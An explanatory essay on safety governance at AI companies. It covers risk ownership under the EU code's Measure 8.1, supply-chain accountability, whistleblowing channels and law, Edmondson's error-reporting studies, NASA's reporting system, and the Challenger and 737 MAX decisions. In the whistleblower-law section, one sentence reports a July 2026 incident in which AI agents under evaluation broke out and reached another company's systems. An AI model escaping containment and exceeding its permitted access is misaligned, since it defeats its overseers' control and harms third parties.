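Even good staff need such assignments. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code for general-purpose AI praised the staff of the European AI Office, which helps enforce those rules. But the staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan the latest AI developments and work out what they meant for the office. The experts' statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, recommends a separate unit to do this.

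Finance practitioners told FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, that risks such as technology failures are best owned by the decision-makers closest to where the risk arises. In an AI company, that would be the person who runs the research or the product. She knows the system and can change it, but she is likely to want it released on time, so someone else has to check her judgement.

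Ownership can also lapse when people move. The "orphaned" systems and missing "chain of custody" that Drage and colleagues heard about are failures of handover. A written handover would state what the model is for, where nobody should use it, which faults are known, which warnings are still open and who the next owner is. The previous owner would remain responsible until the successor signed. Written handovers matter most for choices that leave no visible trace. A monitoring team that inherits a health-care model has little chance of noticing that the model treats spending as a measure of illness unless somebody wrote that down. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* notes that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten. Companies therefore have to keep records before they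 know they will need them. It is unknown how many faults written handovers would catch in AI teams, but they take little effort.

Banks separate their checks into three *lines of defence*. The first line consists of the people who take risks in the course of business, and they own those risks. Specialists in the second line monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors in the third line check whether the other two are doing their jobs. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) calls the model "a force for good" but acknowledges that it has contributed to isolated pockets of knowledge and disputes over who is accountable.

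The bystander formula suggests why several lines can catch fewer faults than expected. Suppose each of three lines would catch 80% of dangerous faults if it worked as though it were the only one. Together, they would catch 99.2%. If each relaxes because the others exist and catches only 50%, the total falls to 87.5%, not much better than one diligent line at a third of the cost. Both totals hold only if the lines fail independently. If all three rely on the same test report, an error in the report gets past all of them. Each line therefore needs its own task and some information of its own.

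### The four roles in the EU's code

The EU has adapted this arrangement for companies that make the most advanced AI models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary tool companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The safety chapter concerns very few firms (its drafters assumed about 5 to 15). Measure 8.1 of that chapter divides the management of systemic risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models, into four responsibilities.

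Imagine that a company is about to release a model, and that early tests suggest it could help criminals break into computer networks.

*Ownership* of a risk falls to the executives who run the business activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product. They assign parts of it to the managers below them. The head of research, who wants to release her model, must also manage the danger from it and the response if something goes badly wrong. This prevents her from treating safety as another department's problem.

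*Support and monitoring* goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps with the risk assessments and checks how the company handles them. This executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. This prevents the head of research from being the only judge of whether her own model is safe. In the example, the risk officer could insist on a harder test using professional hackers.

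*Assurance* means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. The two executives may have worked together for years and settled on a test that is too easy, and without assurance the board would hear only their account of the test.

*Oversight* belongs to a board committee in its supervisory role, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Without it, the auditor's findings could end up with the executives she has criticised, who could ignore them. Someone with authority over those executives has to ask why the company chose the easy test.

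Smaller companies can follow a simpler version, in which one board member may take primary responsibility for oversight. Under Measure 8.2, a company must also give the people in these roles suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This is sensible, because a risk officer who cannot run her own tests has to trust the team she is monitoring.

The weakness of Measure 8.1 is that a company can satisfy much of it by filling in an organisation chart. Under the European Commission's text, a company is presumed to have met the measure if it has assigned the roles as described and the arrangement suits the risks. A chart cannot show whether the people who ought to object to a release would do so, which is partly why Measure 8.3 deals with risk culture.

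### When the hands belong to different companies

A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool from a small firm that built it by adapting a much larger firm's general model, and no one manages all three organisations. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they often considered the questions in responsible-AI guidelines to be beyond their power, ability or responsibility.

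The cause they emphasise is modularity, the practice of building large systems from components that programmers can use without knowing what is inside. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the work, this keeps big projects manageable but breaks up the knowledge needed for ethical judgement. An engineer who uses a component may not know whether its training data were biased, and the engineer who made it may not know where it will be used. In one respect, this is worse than the seizure experiment, because all the students heard the whole fit, while people in a supply chain may each see only a part that seems harmless.

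Later research treats the problem as lasting. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor itself among four common barriers to responsible practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the warning that people who take responsibility only for the components they control may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes nine conditions under which accountability for AI breaks down, including when responsibility is split between roles within a firm and between firms.

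AI components are also harder to separate than most. A mechanic can remove a car's failed brakes and examine them, but *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares an AI system to a blended soup. Different combinations of source models and datasets may produce final models that behave identically, so that testing a model's behaviour cannot reveal which combination went into it. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, and call tracing harms to their source an addressable technical challenge. Both can be right if each supplier records what it uses and changes as it builds, since that information may be impossible to recover from the finished product.

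Such records are often missing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly redirect blame to another. Regulators can sometimes stop this by holding one company responsible. The US communications regulator, for example, fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

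A hospital at the end of the supply chain may not know about a danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three possible reasons, and each seems to need a different remedy. A supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, so it needs a duty to disclose. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, so a duty to disclose would not help and someone has to test for the risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. Only monitoring by the hospital is likely to catch that kind of risk, and the hospital then needs a way to warn the suppliers.

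The same work proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while the organisation using the AI remains primarily responsible. The 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* disaster shows the value of making one party responsible before blame is settled. After the oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers, the US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims. Thompson notes that four years later, investigations and lawsuits still had not entirely settled which companies and individuals were responsible. Victims would have had to wait years for compensation if it had depended on settling that question first.

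However, a hospital buying AI is usually much smaller than BP was. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, AI supply chains are consolidating around a few important providers, some of which may become "too big to fail". A hospital has little power to make such a company share information. Holding the hospital responsible first is fair only if the law also requires its suppliers to tell it what they know.

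### Do named owners become scapegoats?

Naming an owner also gives a company someone to blame. According to an article from NEBHE, a New England higher-education body, looking for a single culprit can obscure serious faults in a system and make that person an unfair scapegoat. The objection has some force in AI, where engineers at TCX already felt that they took the blame because they did the work. An executive can also misuse a named role by "taking responsibility" without suffering any consequences, which tends to end the search for causes.

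Thompson concedes much of this, agreeing that a great organisational failure often does more damage than any individual could fairly answer for. He therefore proposes naming people in advance and giving them the narrower duty of monitoring how the organisation works and changing it or recommending changes. An overseer who neglects this duty answers for the neglect, even if many others contributed to the disaster. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands "requires creating more hands", although their duties are more precise.

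He wants these overseers to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they cannot plead ignorance. The two requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it most. Measure 8.1 eases this conflict by giving the roles to different people. The head of research has the knowledge, and the risk officer is more independent.

Refusing to name anyone also causes problems. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report cited a "failure of imagination" and said that "information was not shared". Thompson complains that a reader cannot tell who should have shared it, and so cannot tell which jobs to redesign. He wants investigators to establish who did what even when they do not intend to punish anyone, much as a just culture separates learning from discipline.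 He offers his cases as illustrations, and they do not prove that organisations with named overseers have fewer disasters.

His argument suggests how to tell an owner from a scapegoat. An owner can delay a release, has the staff and money to investigate, and keeps a record of what she asked for. If she requested another month of testing and the chief executive refused, the record shows that he is the one who should explain. Someone named as owner without these protections has a strong reason to play down faults, even though everyone else is supposed to report them to her.

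## How a worker's concern gets raised

Many people who notice a fault in a system never tell its owner. A tester at an AI company, for example, might check whether a new model can break into computer networks. The model scores low, and her team is pleased. She then sees in the logs that the test software crashed in a third of the runs and recorded every crash as a failure by the model, so the low score may mean very little. Before she reports this, she has to decide whether the problem is real, whether speaking up will help, how it could harm her, and whom to tell.

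A worker may drop a concern at any of four steps. Suppose that 70% of workers with a concern trust their own judgement, 60% of those think a report would help, 50% of those accept the consequences for themselves, and 90% of those find someone to tell. Then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 19%, of concerns are reported. A hotline that raised the last figure to 100% would bring the total to 21%. Getting 80% of people to accept the consequences, instead of 50%, would bring it to 30%. A company won't know its own percentages, but before it buys a hotline, it can ask which step stops most of its staff.

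### Four decisions

A worker who notices a possible problem has to decide whether it is real. Early signs are ambiguous, and other people's silence looks like evidence that nothing is wrong. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of a 1996 paper by Amy Edmondson, describes a patient who had just had heart surgery. A bag of lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, was hanging where there should have been heparin, which prevents clots. An evening nurse found it more than 24 hours after the patient's admission, by which time at least six professionals had shared responsibility for his care. A tester who doubts results that three colleagues have already signed off is in a similar position. Meetings may not help, because groups mostly discuss what all their members already know, according to research cited in Edmondson's 1999 paper. An observation that only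 one person has made is therefore likely to go unmentioned. It helps if a company accepts reports of things that merely look odd and has someone with more time find out whether anything is wrong.

Edmondson reasoned that people reveal errors when they believe that their team will not reject them and that it can do something useful with the information. They stop believing the information will be useful when the release date looks fixed or when the last two reports got no reply.

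A worker who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent, and may lose a promotion, a pay rise or a good assignment. In AI, the money at stake can be large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 to keep his right to criticise the company. A tester who asks to repeat a test before a launch also has to consider that she might be wrong. If the second test shows that the model is harmless, her colleagues may remember that she delayed the launch.

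The obvious person to tell about a concern may be the one who caused the problem. A worker who doesn't know of an alternative, or doesn't trust it, may keep waiting for a better moment until the model is already on sale.

### Better-led wards with more errors

Edmondson's 1996 study gives some of the best-known evidence on the third decision, although she set out to test a different prediction, that hospital units with better leadership would have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight randomly selected units at two urban teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about how their unit worked.

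Units that rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking matched the order of the error rates except for one unit.

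In the punitive wards that Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said the response made her feel like a naughty toddler. In the open wards, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson told the magazine that these differences were a feature of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, not of the hospital's culture as a whole. A company that surveys all its staff and reports one average could therefore miss a frightened team of eight.

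Errors that the investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them correlated strongly with coaching (0.79), while the correlation for errors that also turned up in the charts was weak and not statistically significant (0.31). This difference is the most persuasive detail, because both kinds should have risen if good managers had caused mistakes. Still, the sample was only eight units, and a direct survey measure of willingness to report fell short of significance. Edmondson acknowledged that actual errors were "confounded inextricably with detected errors", so she could show that the open units probably hid fewer mistakes but not that they made fewer.

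### When more reports are good news

The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that get reported. Suppose one ward makes 100 errors a month and reports 20% of them, while another makes 60 and reports 70%. The first ward files 20 reports and the second files 42, so the safer ward looks about twice as dangerous. If the hospital gives a prize for the fewest reports, it rewards the first ward for underreporting, and the second ward may report fewer of its errors the next year.

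Reports can rise because staff are speaking up more or because safety is getting worse. To tell which, managers need a second count that does not depend on staff being willing to report, such as the errors auditors find in a random sample of records. If reports of near misses double while audits find no more errors than before, staff are probably speaking up more. If both counts double, the ward is becoming less safe.

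Edmondson's result means that a low count of reported errors alone cannot show whether patients are safer. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, treat fewer reported errors as evidence that they are, and may be right about the wards they studied.

### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson's 1999 study surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. They responded to statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also rated how often their team sought feedback, asked for help, talked about errors and tried new methods, which Edmondson called learning behaviour. Managers outside each team, who received its work, rated the team separately.

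Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team and 0.60 when outside managers rated it. The second figure is more trustworthy, because members who are happy with their team may rate it highly on everything. Squaring that figure suggests that psychological safety accounts for about 36% of the variation between teams in the learning behaviour managers observed. Teams felt safer when they had a supportive leader and enough resources and information.

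Edmondson also measured whether members believed their team could succeed at its work, which is close to believing that speaking up would help. Once she controlled for psychological safety, this belief did not improve her prediction of members' own ratings, and it only slightly improved her prediction of the outsiders' ratings. Fear seems to have silenced people at this company more than a sense of futility did. An AI company may differ, because a furniture team can usually fix its own product, while the tester depends on people well above her to delay a release.

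The study measured teams at one point in time, so feeling safe may be a result of a team's learning and success as well as a cause. Much of the behaviour was also fairly mild. Asking customers what they think of a chair takes less nerve than telling a head of research that her results are void.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation addresses the fear of punishment by sending reports to an organisation that cannot punish anyone. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* recounts that United Airlines had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but shared the lesson only with its own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can penalise them, set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon decided that people would say more to NASA, which has no such power. NASA has run the Aviation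 Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

A report goes through five stages:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened, online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming her.
3. An analyst may telephone her to clear up a detail.
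4. NASA sends the strip back to her as a dated receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes everything else that might identify her or anyone she mentioned, and destroys the original.
5. Reports chosen for full analysis go into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons from some of them in a monthly newsletter.

Most of the analysts are retired from the jobs they read about, though NASA also employs active pilots.

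The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) offers limited immunity. The regulator will not use a worker's report against her, but it can still learn of the violation in some other way and find that she broke a rule. It then waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it involved no crime or accident and did not show her to be unqualified; the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years; and she filed her report within ten days of the event, or of when she should have known about it. Reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with names attached.

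A pilot who holds the receipt can prove that she reported, even though NASA no longer knows who she is. The ten-day limit makes staying silent risky, because a pilot who hasn't reported by then has no protection if a colleague or a radar record identifies her.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. The increase doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous, because the number of reports also depends on other factors. For example, the annual total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic kept aircraft on the ground. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. One alert led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger, repositioned X on a stretch of closed pavement that crews might mistake for a taxiway. ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself, so NASA had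 to rely on the airport to make the change.

### What an AI company could copy

The easiest feature to copy is the use of a separate recipient, since a company could pay an outside body to receive reports, remove names and pass on the substance. The company could also promise not to discipline anyone who reports their own honest mistake within ten days. Boldmethod, an aviation website, describes a closer model for a single firm. Individual airlines run confidential programmes for their own employees, and these also offer some immunity.

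The follow-up telephone call used by ASRS is also worth copying. Reports are confidential but not anonymous at first, so an analyst can call a pilot to ask what she meant before NASA removes her identifying details. A company that accepts only anonymous reports can't ask such questions, unless its system lets staff exchange messages with a reporter they cannot identify.

Other features of aviation reporting transfer badly to AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who wrote it because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but perhaps four people have seen the tester's logs, so any accurate account of them will point to her. Pilots fear penalties from the FAA, whereas an AI engineer has no licence to lose and mainly fears her employer. An outside body can protect her from dismissal only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

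ASRS also exists mainly for reporting slips and hazards, and NASA (2017) has stated that it is not a whistleblowing system. A system like it would suit a tester who forgot to check for crashes and wants others to avoid the same mistake. A company needs another channel for a tester who thinks the head of research knows about the crashes and intends to release the model anyway, because a newsletter about lessons learned would not address a deliberate decision.

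A scheme shared by several AI companies would solve two of these problems. A larger pool of reports would make each reporter harder to identify, and a warning from one company would reach its competitors, whereas United's warning never reached TWA. A draft US defence programme would do part of this. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's note, the programme would take protected reports of AI incidents from service members, civilian staff and contractors, shield proprietary and classified information, and share the lessons. Punishment would not be its aim.

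### Where an AI worker can go now

A worker's manager is usually the best person to tell first about a worrying test result, because he can have the test repeated that afternoon. The drawback is that he may have promised his own boss a release date.

If she doesn't trust him, she may have an anonymous internal line. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires one at large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, explain that the company must bring such reports to its leaders' attention and update the reporter every month on what it is doing. The monthly update bears on the second decision, since it gives her some evidence of whether speaking helps. (What the companies have published about their own whistleblowing policies is a separate matter,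 as is who has the authority to stop a release.)

A worker could write to the board, or to the committee that oversees risk. Directors can overrule the chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and depend on him for much of what they know. SB 53 does not name directors among the people she can tell with legal protection, though they arguably qualify as people with authority over her.

Outside the company, a worker can report a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority or the European AI Office, which has an online tool for whistleblowers. A regulator can demand documents that she could not safely take herself. Going to the press or posting online may bring pressure faster than reporting to an authority, but she cannot undo it, and it has the least legal protection. Kodama and Chen advise talking to a lawyer before reporting to an outside authority, and even before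 using an internal channel. That is sensible advice, but needing a lawyer to tell her own employer about a broken test gives a worker a good reason not to report it.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53 and the EU rules are in force, while the US AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

| Rule | Who is covered | Which concerns | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff in California who assess or manage risk at developers of the largest models | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Ban on retaliation and on contracts that prevent reporting; workers can sue |
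| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Anyone who works for a company that has signed | Systemic risks from the company's models | The company's commitment not to retaliate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to AI by Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers with contracts under EU law, from August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | Enforceable protection from retaliation |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees of AI companies; contractors too in the version attached to the defence bill | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of law | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

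SB 53 protects fewer people than its publicity suggests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The tester probably qualifies because assessing risk is her job, but a data engineer who happened to read the same logs probably doesn't. He has a second route, because California protects any employee who reports what he reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, and SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the framework includes a commitment to run valid hacking tests before release, he can report that the company has broken it, though a vaguer framework would give him less protection.

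The threshold for danger is also high. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and someone who has found a fault in a test has little idea how many people it might hurt. The law asks only for "reasonable cause to believe", but a cautious worker may not want to risk a court finding her belief unreasonable. SB 53 does not protect the hospital technician whose model misses sick patients, because her employer has not trained one of the largest models and the act's list of catastrophic risks covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI systems and loss of control, but not bad diagnoses.

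The 2019 EU Directive is broader in some ways. Once a worker shows that she reported a breach and was then treated badly, her employer must prove that it had other grounds for the treatment. This matters because a company can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is the real one. The Directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches of law, and some of the dangers that worry AI staff don't involve one.

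Existing US federal law protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but it generally protects private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and her co-authors, who campaign for stronger protection, think this gap is the best argument for the US bill. They imagine an OpenAI employee who warned a government body before the July 2026 incident, in which agents under evaluation broke out and reached another company's systems. They argue that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her. The bill would cover her without requiring her to name a law that the company had broken. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration.

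Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the armed services committee had passed the Senate's. If the stand-alone bill does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

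Legal protection mostly reduces what a worker risks by speaking up, and it does so late, after an employer has already punished someone. It cannot make a tester surer of what she saw. A court can also restore her salary more easily than her standing with colleagues, and the nurses Edmondson studied seem to have feared losing that standing at least as much as losing pay.

### Secrecy and outside disclosure

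Employers have serious reasons to keep their work confidential. A criminal group that stole a model could use it with the safeguards removed, and companies that sign the EU's code must defend their models against insiders as well as outside attackers. A detailed account of a dangerous ability may teach someone how to obtain it. A competitor could copy a leaked training method without paying to develop it. Confidentiality can also encourage people to report problems. ASRS works because NASA keeps reporters' identities secret, and engineers who expect to see their doubts in a newspaper may stop writing them down, which would leave the company with fewer warnings.

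One reason to take a concern outside the company is that people outside it bear the risk. If the tester's model helps criminals break into a hospital's network, patients will suffer for a decision they knew nothing about. Another is that the company is judging its own product under pressure to sell it. Outsiders may also be the only people who can warn other companies whose models have the same fault.

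Companies can keep much of their information confidential and still let workers raise concerns. For example, a worker can say publicly that a company rushes its tests without revealing any source code. An agreement never to disparage an employer protects its reputation more than its secrets, so the need for security cannot justify it. In a 2024 open letter, staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

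The main conflict is over sharing evidence. An official may not believe the tester without the logs, but the logs may describe both how the model works and how to attack a network with it. Security monitoring also makes the tester easier to identify. Records of who opened which files help a company catch a thief, but they also show who read the crash reports the day before an anonymous complaint arrived. To keep its anonymous line anonymous, a company has to forbid managers to search those records for the person who used it.

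A regulator that can keep information confidential resolves most of this, because the tester can describe the fault and let officials demand the logs themselves. This fails if the officials lack the expertise to understand her or don't act. The EU Directive protects her in going public if she has reported the breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Under SB 53, a tester in California can try a federal authority if the attorney general does nothing, but the act does not protect her if she calls a journalist.

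## How a raised concern leads to a decision

In many disasters, somebody had already warned of the danger and the organisation went ahead anyway. Kroll and colleagues drew on studies of accidents including Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They argue that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept their organisations from acting. They therefore reject the common view that such events are freak accidents.

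The finding comes from disasters, so it cannot show how often warnings are right. Investigators look for earlier warnings after an accident, but nobody looks for warnings about accidents that never happened. Suppose a company receives 200 serious warnings a year and two are correct. If it ignores both, an inquiry will find two clear warnings, even though the company received them along with 198 others. A company that stopped for every warning would never launch anything, so it has to decide which warnings it will stop for and how much proof it requires.

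### The night before the *Challenger* launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. They feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. On the earlier flight with the coldest rings, at 53°F (12°C), soot had leaked past a seal. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

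Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how Thiokol reversed this advice. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reportedly said that he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of the launch. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

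Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this because Boisjoly had no figures linking temperature to failure. Someone also pointed out that soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F.

Proof of failure was the wrong standard for deciding whether to delay. If a delay would prevent a disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster exceeds *D*/*L*, where *D* is the loss from the delay and *L* is the loss from the disaster. If the loss from the disaster would be a hundred times as large, that threshold is 1%, but a manager who demands proof of failure sets it close to 100%.

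The officials with the final say heard none of this argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to pass it up, although a colleague had suggested doing so. The launch director and the two most senior programme officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They also had not known that Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of seal damage, six times in a row. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the usual anomaly reports did not mention it. The Presidential Commission found that managers were by then treating the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk, which is an example of normalisation of deviance.

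The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, but Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission also thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Officials had a strong motive to say the same after the disaster, but the launch director was specific. The written launch criteria allowed temperatures down to 31°F, and he said he would not have launched if he had known the limit should be 53°F. Putting the correct limit in the criteria might have stopped the launch even though two engineers' persistent objections did not.

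### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

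People at Boeing had known of the danger for years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to check the aircraft on behalf of the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2015, one of these authorised employees asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. Another warning about faulty readings followed a test flight in 2016, but colleagues discounted it.

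Keith Leverkuhn, who ran Boeing's 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign in March 2016 that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Teal told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken to respond to it. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Boeing had named someone to approve the design, but he lacked the facts he needed to judge it.

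Both men were under commercial pressure. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and senior staff kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. After the aircraft's first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

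Ed Pierson, a Boeing factory supervisor, told the 737's general manager in 2018 that the military would halt production if it had safety problems like those he was seeing. He testified that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson was worried about production quality, not MCAS, so a halt might not have prevented the crashes. The exchange is still evidence, based on Pierson's account, of how Boeing weighed a warning against its schedule. The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report judged Boeing harshly, but they relied heavily on the company's own emails and on interviews with its managers.

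Quantifying the danger did not resolve the concern either. According to Good Morning America, an FAA analysis found the potential for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, or roughly one every three years, if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The FAA had this estimate after the first crash but did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second.

### Culture permits an action but does not perform it

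Boisjoly could speak freely, so it is not clear that more psychological safety would have helped him. He showed his photographs of the damaged seals, argued until he saw that nobody was listening, and later said that managers had the right to make the decision.

Kroll and colleagues call culture a "permitting frame", meaning that it affects which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate but does not carry them out. For example, culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior pilot's decision stands depends on whether the airline has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a much larger one. Someone who is allowed to raise a concern still has to win the argument each time, unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive.

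Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as a component, citing the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about it as if it were an operating system to install. Training courses, official critics and disaster exercises become hazards themselves if people conclude that safety is solved and stop looking for problems. In experiments on team dynamics, appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training improves safety, particularly where it helps people overcome hierarchy.

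Their argument rests on case studies and organisational theory, and part of it is hard to disprove. If an exercise fails to prevent an accident, someone can always reply that the culture was too weak. The claim about agreeing beforehand is easier to test. Researchers could compare companies with written rules for stopping a launch to similar companies that decide case by case, and count how often a serious warning led to a delay.

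### Tools that connect a warning to a decision

In a *premortem*, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines before a launch that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This makes doubts easier to voice because the team has asked everyone for them. The tester mentioned earlier, whose software recorded crashed runs as failures by the AI model, could write "our hacking test was broken and nobody noticed" in a premortem without accusing a colleague.

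The list has no effect until someone turns its serious items into conditions. For example, the company might agree that a test is void if more than 5% of its runs crash. A third of the tester's runs crashed, so under this rule she would only have to show the logs, rather than persuade the head of research that the model might be dangerous.

In a *blameless review*, people examine an incident to find out what made the error likely, rather than whom to punish. Recklessness can still lead to discipline, as in a just culture. Reviews need an automatic trigger, because people who have come to accept a fault may not think it needs a review, as happened with the O-rings. Each review also needs to end with someone required to make a repair.

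*Stop authority* is the power to halt a launch without first convincing everyone else. Thiokol effectively had it, since Hardy would not launch against the company's advice, but NASA officials could press Thiokol to change that advice. Whoever has this power should therefore not depend for business or promotion on the people who want to launch. A company can also make a stop harder to reverse than to impose, for example by requiring that written reasons for any reversal go to the next level of management. If NASA had required that, the senior officials would have learned of the dispute before the launch.

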